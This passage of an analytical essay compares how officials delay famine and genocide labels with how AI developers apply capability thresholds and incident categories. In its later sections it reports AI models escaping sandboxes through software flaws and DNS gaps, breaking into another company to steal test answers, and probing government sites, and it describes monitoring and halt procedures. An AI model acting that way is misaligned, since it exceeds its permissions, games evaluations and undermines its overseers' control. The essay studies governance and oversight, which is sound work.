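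A separate committee of experts reviews the analysis before the IPC announces a famine. Global Issues' *IPC Officially Declares Famine; More than Half a Million Starving in Gaza* (2025) describes it as independent quality control. The committee's members cannot send convoys or open border crossings, so using the word "famine" does not commit them to anything.

On 22 August 2025 the IPC announced that there was famine in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) wrote that "the time for debate and hesitation has passed" and that a delay of even a few days would cost lives. WFP, the UN's food aid agency, counted four earlier IPC warnings since November 2023. But a famine finding does not oblige any government to act. After a ceasefire that October, more food reached Gaza, and in December the IPC reported that no part of the territory was still in famine.

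Fixed thresholds make it harder to apply or withhold the label for political reasons, but they can also delay it. The third threshold is based on deaths, so some people whom a declaration might have saved must already have died. WFP noted that Gaza had crossed the thresholds for food consumption and malnutrition weeks before the announcement. The thresholds also depend on data from places that are hard to reach. Analysts thought conditions in North Gaza were at least as bad as in Gaza Governorate, but the finding did not cover North Gaza because they had too little data. Israel's government rejected the finding and accused the IPC of bending its own criteria.

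A government that controls access can affect the finding without arguing about the word. Al Jazeera's *What has led to a famine being confirmed in Gaza?* lists Sudan in 2024 among the few earlier cases in which the IPC had found famine. In December of that year, Sudan's government suspended its cooperation with the IPC, just before the IPC reported that famine had spread to more areas. The IPC published anyway, and in November 2025 it found famine in El Fasher, which the Rapid Support Forces had besieged for about eighteen months. The IPC could apply the label without the government's cooperation, but doing so did not break the siege. A stricter system might treat a refusal to admit surveyors as a reason to assume the worst.

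The United Nations' special adviser on the prevention of genocide gathers information, gives early warning and recommends action, but the mandate does not allow the adviser to determine whether genocide has occurred. Buchwald and Keith think this limit keeps attention on prevention and avoids some of the harm that arguments over terminology can do. The restriction covers only that office, and other UN investigators have made their own findings, including one in 2016 that Islamic State had committed genocide.

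Britain's stated policy is that "competent judicial bodies", not governments, should determine whether genocide has occurred. Courts have no troops to send or allies to protect, so they have less reason than ministers to avoid answering. But courts are slow. The International Court of Justice ruled on Myanmar seven years after The Gambia sued and nine years after the attacks. In *Al-Haq*, British ministers could say that a finding of genocide was for the courts, while the High Court left the question of risk to ministers, so nobody independent of the government answered that question.

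The policy has not always stopped ministers from commenting either. In 2016 Prime Minister David Cameron said there was "a very strong case" for calling Islamic State's crimes genocide. Lammy (2025) wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee on 1 September about the F-35 exports. Shehadi (2025) quotes him as saying that the government had "carefully considered" the risk of genocide and had "not concluded" that Israel was acting with the necessary intent. Gibson (2025) wrote in *David Lammy's Gaza cowardice* that this looked like a departure from the policy of leaving the question to the courts. According to Middle East Eye's *'Disingenuous': UK government slammed for not concluding Israel committing genocide*, Lammy also relied on the fact that the International Court had not found Israel in breach of the Convention. The phrase "not concluded" is useful to a government because it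 can mean either that officials rejected the charge or that they are still considering it.

The Dutch government asked an advisory commission whether governments could properly make statements about genocide. The commission said they could if they based them on rigorous analysis, but that preventive action should come first. In December 2017 the Dutch foreign minister said that Islamic State had most likely committed genocide. This arrangement gives ministers independent advice while leaving the decision to them, so it offers some protection against careless use of the word but not much against delay.

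### Making officials certify that there is no genocide

In most of these arrangements, nothing happens until someone applies the label, so an official who wants to avoid action can delay applying it. Senator Pell's Prevention of Genocide Act of September 1988 would have reversed this for Iraq by keeping sanctions in place until the president certified that Iraq was not committing genocide or using chemical weapons. The Iraqi army was attacking Kurdish villages with these weapons at the time. The sanctions would have cut off US credits and military sales, banned imports of Iraqi oil, and required US representatives to vote against international loans to Iraq.

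On 13 September the State Department told Congress that it "could not characterize Iraqi actions as 'genocide'" on the evidence it had. Under a law that requires a finding of genocide before sanctions begin, that doubt would let trade continue. Under Pell's bill it would have kept the sanctions in place, because lifting them required certification that Iraq was not committing genocide. Officials who wanted to restore trade would have needed to look for better evidence and sign their names to what they found.

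The Senate passed the bill unanimously. Buchwald and Keith write that the House declined to adopt even a weakened version, but the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes for Iraq Sanctions* reported at the time that the House had passed a milder bill of its own by 388 votes to 18. The House bill would have banned sales of goods that Iraq could put to military use, and would have threatened stronger sanctions unless the president certified that Iraq had stopped using chemical weapons. The Senate version would also have stopped $1.1 billion in agricultural credits. Neither bill became law.

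Two years later, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, Congress did pass restrictions that the president could lift only by certifying that Iraq was complying with several treaties, including the Genocide Convention. By then the United States had little trade with Iraq to protect. Reversing the default removes the benefit of silence once the law is in force, but legislators can be as reluctant to pass such a law as officials are to use a label. Even after it passes, a president eager to restore trade might sign a certificate without examining the evidence closely, and a false suspicion could keep sanctions on an innocent country.

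The law on aid after military coups uses only half of this method. It requires a certification before aid resumes, but in practice it applies only once officials have called the takeover a coup.

### Setting a deadline and requiring reasons

The State Department took up to sixteen months to decide whether Islamic State had committed genocide. Few people doubted that the group meant to destroy the Yezidis, because it came close to saying so in its own publications. The case of Christians was harder because Islamic State claimed to offer them the choice of paying a special tax, which might suggest that it did not intend to destroy them. Two Christian organisations answered in a 278-page report that the tax was a pretence and left those who paid it open to further abuse. Some officials also worried that naming some groups would seem to treat the suffering of others as less important.

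In December 2015 Congress used the annual spending law to give Secretary of State John Kerry 90 days to evaluate attacks on religious minorities in the Middle East, including whether they amounted to mass atrocities or genocide. On 17 March 2016, the day of the deadline, Kerry announced that Islamic State was responsible for genocide against groups including Yezidis, Christians and Shia Muslims. The House had passed a resolution calling the crimes genocide two days earlier, and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum had reached the same conclusion about the Yezidis the previous November, but the date of Kerry's speech is hard to explain without the deadline.

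The same clause covered the Rohingya in Burma. The State Department's report, released alongside Kerry's statement, described mob violence and discriminatory laws but did not say whether these amounted to genocide or mass atrocities. Officials apparently read the law as requiring an evaluation but not a label. Buchwald and Keith connect this with American hopes for the civilian government that Burmese voters had just elected. Washington eased its sanctions on Burma two months later. In August 2017 the army began the attacks that drove about 700,000 Rohingya out of the country.

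This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history of these labels offers, because officials addressed both questions under the same law and on the same day. The facts were less clear for the Rohingya. In early 2016 few observers claimed outright that they were already victims of genocide, so "no" or "not yet" might have been an honest answer, but the department gave neither. The United States was already bombing Islamic State and had no relationship with it to preserve, while it wanted a good relationship with Burma.

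Congress could have closed this gap by requiring an answer of yes, no or unable to say, with published reasons. Allowing "unable to say" matters because a deadline can also force an answer before the evidence is ready. In February 2016 Kerry told Congress that he had asked for "some reevaluation" of the position of Christians, which implies that his staff had not at first found genocide against them. He then included them without explaining the legal basis. He may have been right, but the question of including them drew the intense lobbying that Buchwald and Keith expect when a label automatically triggers a consequence. No consequence was automatic here, but many campaigners believed that military protection or reparations would follow.

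### Adding levels to the scale

Before 2025 the World Health Organization had only one formal level of international emergency. Member states amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and since 19 September 2025 the director-general has been able to declare a second, higher level, a "pandemic emergency". It applies to a communicable disease that has spread widely across countries, overwhelms their health systems and seriously disrupts society or the economy, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require rapid, coordinated international action. The United States rejected the amendments and is not bound by them.

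The words "at high risk" should allow the director-general to act before the worst has happened. Having a higher level may also make an ordinary emergency seem less drastic, and so easier to declare. But the delay over Ebola in 2014 was in declaring an ordinary emergency. After that outbreak, an expert review proposed an intermediate alert that WHO could issue before a full emergency, but the 2024 amendments did not create one.

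People may also wait until a crisis reaches the top of a scale before they respond. Hunger is already killing people in the fourth phase of the IPC hunger scale, but only the fifth is called famine. The State Department improvised a lower level in May 1994, when Christopher approved the phrase "acts of genocide", and his officials kept to it for three weeks. A scale with several levels works better if each has its own response, so that people act at the lower levels too and change what they do when the level rises.

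Attaching larger benefits to the top level brings back the problem of automatic consequences. Under the pandemic agreement that WHO's members adopted in May 2025, participating manufacturers would aim to make a fifth of their vaccines and treatments available to WHO during a pandemic emergency. That would give countries without factories a reason to want the emergency declared early, and countries hoping to keep supplies at home a reason to want it declared late.

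### Which part of the incentive each remedy changes

An official can stay silent, act, or be seen not to act. Each remedy changes a different part of that choice but leaves some other way to avoid the duty.

| Remedy | What it changes for the official | How avoidance can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Playbook of options | Makes acting easier to organise | Considering every step and taking none |
| Acting on risk | Removes the need to prove intent before speaking or acting | Judging the risk to be low, often in secret |
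| Outside classifier | Takes away the choice of label | Withholding data, or ignoring the finding |
| Reversed default | Makes silence as costly as the sanctions it leaves in place | Blocking the law, or certifying carelessly |
| Deadline with reasons | Makes silence visible on a fixed date | Describing the facts without giving an answer |
| Graded levels | Lowers the cost of the first label | Staying on a lower level |

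The reversed default puts the most pressure on officials, so it is probably the hardest to enact. The other options could work better together. An outside body could assess the risk on a fixed timetable, and the government would then have to publish, by a set date, what it would do or why it would do nothing. Buchwald and Keith's objection would have less force against this than against automatic sanctions, because the government would have to respond but would not have to take any particular step. It could still decide to stay out, but it would have to say so while others had time to object.

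The deadline would have to suit the speed of the killing. If the 90-day limit that Congress set in 2015 had applied to Rwanda from 7 April 1994, a decision on whether the killing was genocide would have been due on 6 July, two days after the RPF took Kigali.

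## Whether AI emergency categories would be avoided in the same way

The companies that build the most capable AI models have written their own trigger categories. In published policies, they name dangerous abilities, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and commit to specified safeguards or a halt if one of their models reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. Governments have added legal categories for AI accidents, most of which require only a report. The companies have applied several of their own categories early, without waiting for proof. They have been slower to apply categories that would have stopped their work, or have changed what those categories require.

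### The categories and who applies them

Anthropic, which develops Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The third level, ASL-3, requires better protection against theft of the model and measures to stop people using it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

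OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rates its models "High" or "Critical" in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Google DeepMind has a similar policy, with "critical capability levels" and lower alert thresholds that give staff time to prepare. All three developers test and rate their own models.

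The legal categories mostly cover things that have already gone wrong. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition includes loss of control of a model, but only if it causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and an accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

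OpenAI covers the Californian and European rules in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It explains that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so the same event could count under one but not the other.

| Category | Who applies it first | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 | Anthropic | Stronger security and limits on misuse |
| High | OpenAI | Safeguards before release |
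| Critical | OpenAI | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Critical capability level | Google DeepMind | A response plan for that risk |
| Critical safety incident (California) | The developer | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours in an imminent danger |
| Safety incident (New York, from 2027) | The developer | A report within 72 hours |
| Serious incident (EU) | The developer | A report without undue delay |

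If a government could declare an AI emergency, officials would decide whether to use the label. In August 2026 members of Congress were trying to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Whether officials would avoid the label depends on what powers or obligations came with it. Since 1976 US presidents have declared dozens of national emergencies, most of them to impose sanctions, because a declaration gives them extra powers. They have little reason to avoid that label and some reason to overuse it. A closer comparison with Rwanda would be a law that required the government, once it declared an AI emergency, to shut down systems that businesses and voters relied on.

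### Ratings given without proof

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for those safeguards, but said it was acting as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule this out. Two months later OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, while saying it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. By December OpenAI was assuming in advance that new models might pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg).

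In May 1994, the State Department's lawyers thought the evidence for genocide was strong, but Christopher still would not approve using the word without a qualifier. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, acted because they could not rule a danger out. One reason for the difference is that the companies wrote their tests so that doubt led to more safeguards. Senator Pell's bill on Iraq would also have made doubt a reason to act.

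The companies also gave up fairly little by applying these labels. Both had been preparing the safeguards for months and released their products on the day they announced the ratings. Eight days before its release, Anthropic made its label slightly easier to apply by amending its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the access and skill to steal a model. Anthropic may have concluded that the old standard was unrealistic, but its use of the label after this change does not show that it would have applied the label under the original terms.

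### What the "Critical" rating required

OpenAI had promised much more for a model rated Critical. It would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard, as quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026). In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

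In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, using a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Nolan that the unreleased model involved looked "awfully like" one that met the Critical definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but conceded that the flaws the models exploited might not cover "all severity levels". When Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models met the standard, a spokesperson called the breach unprecedented and promised a technical report, but did not answer.

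This is the closest AI parallel to the State Department's briefings in 1994. Informed outsiders thought the definition fitted, and the organisation responsible acknowledged a grave event without saying whether it met the definition. But OpenAI did act. It stopped much of the research computing in which models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, and let each kind of work resume separately. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The Obama administration had handled military aid to Egypt similarly in 2013. It acted without using the label, and so kept control of when to stop.

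The next case involved a different model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical abilities, a conclusion its staff had reached the night before. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet new security requirements and let the rest continue. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause and said that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI was also doing much more monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored.

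The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* cited a view that the slowdown may have been the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models over cyber risk. It also expressed doubt that the restraint would survive commercial pressure.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it formally rated the model, Astra, Critical, the first to receive that rating. Its experts had watched Astra break out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the computer underneath. In a hardened operating system, Astra had combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. Two days after the rating, OpenAI announced the public release in its *Safety overview* (2026).

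OpenAI judged that its safeguards were good enough to release Astra. The model refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Users would get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities only through restricted programmes.

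OpenAI did much of what a Critical rating called for, by its own assessment, but it never halted development completely, and most of the pauses it did make came before it formally applied the rating. By 1 September the big training run had been going again for four days, and the formal rating did not stop any work.

The dates fit two explanations. OpenAI may have acted as soon as it saw the risk and finished its tests afterwards, as one would want a government to do about genocide. Or it may have withheld the label until using it would no longer require OpenAI to stop anything. A harder test would be a model that met the Critical definition while OpenAI's safeguards were plainly unready. The July model, which OpenAI did not rate Critical, may have been such a model.

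### Promises rewritten as models approached them

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety measures. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that no longer promised to pause alone. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the industry should do, and added regular public risk reports. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped, less careful ones would lead AI development. It also said that its tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had not produced the common rules it had hoped for.

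These reasons are serious, but competition was already foreseeable in 2023, and Anthropic dropped the promise when keeping it had become more expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August of that year, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that it had no need to slow down while its own safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. Anthropic says its commitment to scaling safely has not changed.

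In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. A few months' progress by a competitor could therefore lower the standard for everyone, if OpenAI chose to use the clause.

OpenAI can also narrow a promise through its interpretation of the wording. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first OpenAI model classified as High in cybersecurity. Critics said the company's framework therefore required protections against the model misbehaving during heavy internal use. OpenAI replied that those protections applied only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone for long periods, which this model had not shown. Fortune (2026) reported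 a watchdog's claim that the release violated SB 53, which could lead to fines in the millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. After the July breach, in which models reportedly worked alone for days, Johnson asked where the safeguards were now.

On 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI confirmed that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, and that it wanted rules covering training as well as release. That is reasonable, because the July breach happened during internal testing and the older approach had concentrated on risks after release. The same article noted that the leading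 companies had all settled on the "more anodyne term 'pacing'" for slowing down.

The later documents do not look like a simple retreat. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with different safeguards for each. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if that system fails. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage.

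Several of these rules are stricter than the ones they replaced, but they still let the company decide whether the evidence is good enough. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but the company denied this and said the team remained. If outsiders cannot agree on whether the team still exists, they have little means of checking its assessments.

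### Labelling one's own product

In 1994 the United States was deciding how to label another government's crime, whereas an AI developer would be labelling its own product. This changes the incentives in several ways, some of which favour honesty.

A developer knows far more because it designs the tests and keeps the logs, so it can seldom plead the kind of ignorance that US officials claimed in April 1994. It can also make a label less burdensome by building the safeguards in advance, as OpenAI did for Astra, while the State Department could not make troops or aircraft available by writing a better memorandum. A high rating can also be good publicity for a developer, a commercial benefit that a foreign minister does not get from announcing a genocide. OpenAI introduced Astra as its most capable widely released model and, in the next sentence, as the first to reach Critical.

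Other differences make avoidance easier. A company can rewrite its own framework at any time, whereas the United States could not amend the Genocide Convention during the killing. A halt also directly costs the developer money and helps its rivals, and The Next Web reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public.

A developer that stays silent may also face less pressure than the US government did. In Rwanda, journalists, aid workers and survivors were describing the massacres within days, and each new report made the official wording harder to defend. Few outsiders can see into a company's training systems, and reporters cannot press a company to name an event they have never heard of. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reported that OpenAI delayed disclosing an incident in which a model had taken over a wiki page as a message board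 for AI agents. The company was dealing with the Hugging Face breach at the time.

### The pause of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was working on a web-search training task and should have had access only to an offline copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, it took two and a half hours to stop the run.

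A month earlier OpenAI had described a faster procedure. If monitoring detected a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it would page three teams, who were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Reaching the live internet from a supposedly offline environment sounds like such a violation. Either staff missed the deadline, or they put the event in a lower category with no deadline, in which case an internal label determined how long the agent kept running.

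In a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI called the event an "incident" that had exposed a "gap in our controls". It said that its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was false. OpenAI did not base the pause on a Critical rating or a declared loss of control.

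OpenAI first stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the wider decision to Friday 25 September, hours after the company disclosed separate incidents involving federal websites. OpenAI's later account dates the whole pause from 20 September to 1 October, by which time the company had added blocks in two independent layers.

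A safety case can trigger a halt without a dramatic name, because staff can check an assumption such as "the model cannot reach the internet" without deciding whether the model was "rogue". That word caused difficulty after the July breach. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that it fitted if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than a model with malicious goals of its own. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as something to work towards. The company also writes the assumptions, so it could still avoid a halt by assuming less.

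The law probably did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. California's category for loss of control does not apply because nobody was hurt. Exploiting a badly configured filter might count as using deception to get around the developer's controls, but a regulator would also have to show that it materially increased the risk of catastrophe. A few questions to a chatbot would be hard to fit into the European category of serious incidents.

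That left OpenAI's own disclosure policy, announced four days before the event. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can report a suspected case. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, though complex cases can take longer. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company was doing this voluntarily because no industry-wide standard existed. OpenAI met the six-business-day deadline in September.

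The episode is therefore good evidence that a developer will sometimes stop expensive work without any outside rule. But the circumstances favoured restraint, because the July breach had made OpenAI's security a national story and lawmakers were pressing the companies to slow down. The pressure did not come from the White House, as President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

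### The same event under a 30-day rule

Suppose a law had required developers to halt all advanced training for 30 days whenever they declared a "loss of control". If OpenAI had declared one on 20 September, the halt would have lasted until 20 October, nineteen days longer than the real pause. It would have continued even if engineers had fixed the DNS gap on the second day.

OpenAI's lawyers would have had a reasonable argument against declaring an emergency. The monitors detected the agent, staff stopped it, and it did no known damage, so the company never lost control. The argument for declaring one is that the agent spent over two hours doing something its developer had believed impossible. Since the company would have had to apply the label, and its rivals would have kept training while it waited, it would very probably have chosen the first description. It could have called the incident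 "a gap in our controls", which is accurate, as were many of the things US officials said about "acts of genocide".

The imagined law might even have led to a shorter halt than the one that took place. A company that suspends all its most important work and publishes a report about a failed safety assumption gives investigators good evidence that it had lost control, so a cautious lawyer might have advised stopping only the affected run and saying less. Over time the law would also discourage developers from looking for problems. Monitoring already uses a lot of OpenAI's computing, and it would be a far greater burden if each alarm could lead to a month's halt.

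A fixed halt can still be useful. A developer could hardly have denied losing control in July, when its models broke into another company. In that case the rule would have bound a firm that had no intention of stopping, which matters because OpenAI's conduct in September is weak evidence of how less cautious developers would behave. The danger is in applying the same heavy consequence to a stray query to a chatbot, which the company can plausibly call something else.

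### A graded response decided outside the company

Suppose an independent body automatically received every serious containment alarm and assigned it one of three levels. At the lowest level, the developer would stop the affected run and explain what had happened. At the middle level, the developer would also stop similar runs until the independent body had checked the repair. The highest level would apply if a model had caused serious harm or resisted attempts to stop it, and would require a long general halt.

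The event of 20 September fits the middle level best, because the model had crossed a boundary that protected many other runs, but monitoring had worked and nobody was hurt. The result would have been close to what OpenAI did voluntarily, except that the wider pause would have begun when the classifier confirmed the breach, perhaps on the first day. Someone other than OpenAI would also have decided on 1 October that training could resume.

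| Arrangement | Likely label | Likely halt | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | "Incident" | The affected run, then the most capable models, until 1 October | OpenAI |
| Self-declared loss of control, fixed 30 days | Probably none | The affected run, perhaps little more | OpenAI |
| Outside classifier, three levels | Middle level | The affected run and similar ones until the repair passes inspection | The outside body |

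The famine classification system's experts depend on governments for access, and an outside body that classified AI emergencies could fail because of a similar dependence. An AI developer controls access even more completely than a government does. The outside body would need to receive alarms without going through the company's managers, and it would need a rule that treated missing data as a reason to choose the higher level.

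It would also need people who could read the logs quickly. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research have such people and produced their own reports on the July breach, but they did so after the event and with the company's cooperation. A classifier that took weeks to reach an answer would be no help with an agent that had been online for two hours.

The graded arrangement is still the better choice for an event like this, mainly because the developer would gain little by arguing over the name. It would face strong pressure to argue for the lowest level instead of the middle one, but the argument would be over a few days of checking rather than a month's work, and the developer would not decide it.

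### Perplexity as a trigger

Thresholds defined in words leave room for argument over phrases such as "all severity levels". OpenAI has proposed using a number instead. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put forward the idea in November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman, endorsed it. They want the leading developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The measure would be perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

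Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a perplexity that no model could go below without further safeguards.

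A number like this has advantages as a trigger. Anyone with access to the model and the test passage can repeat the calculation, and a company cannot escape the result by choosing a milder phrase. Developers can also calculate it before they turn a model into a product and begin to count on the income.

But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Suppose a developer trains a model to use tools and pursue long tasks. The model becomes much better at breaking into computers, but its perplexity may hardly improve or may even get worse. A limit on perplexity alone would encourage companies to focus on that kind of training.

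The score also depends on the text used in the test. A model scores better on passages it has already seen than on unfamiliar ones, so a developer near the limit would want a difficult test. Scores also vary with how a system divides text into tokens, unless the testers correct for this. An outside body could reduce these problems by keeping the passages secret and running the test itself, but the score would still not measure abilities that prediction does not reflect.

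The English juries who valued stolen goods at 39 shillings also faced a numerical trigger, and they avoided it by undervaluing the goods. U.S. officials in 1994 accepted the facts about Rwanda but changed the words they used to describe them. A developer facing a perplexity limit could distort the measurement, as the juries did, or could build a more dangerous model that actually met the limit.

Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They do say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. Perplexity doesn't measure that, so somebody would have to make a judgement in words, probably when they had strong reasons to avoid the honest answer.
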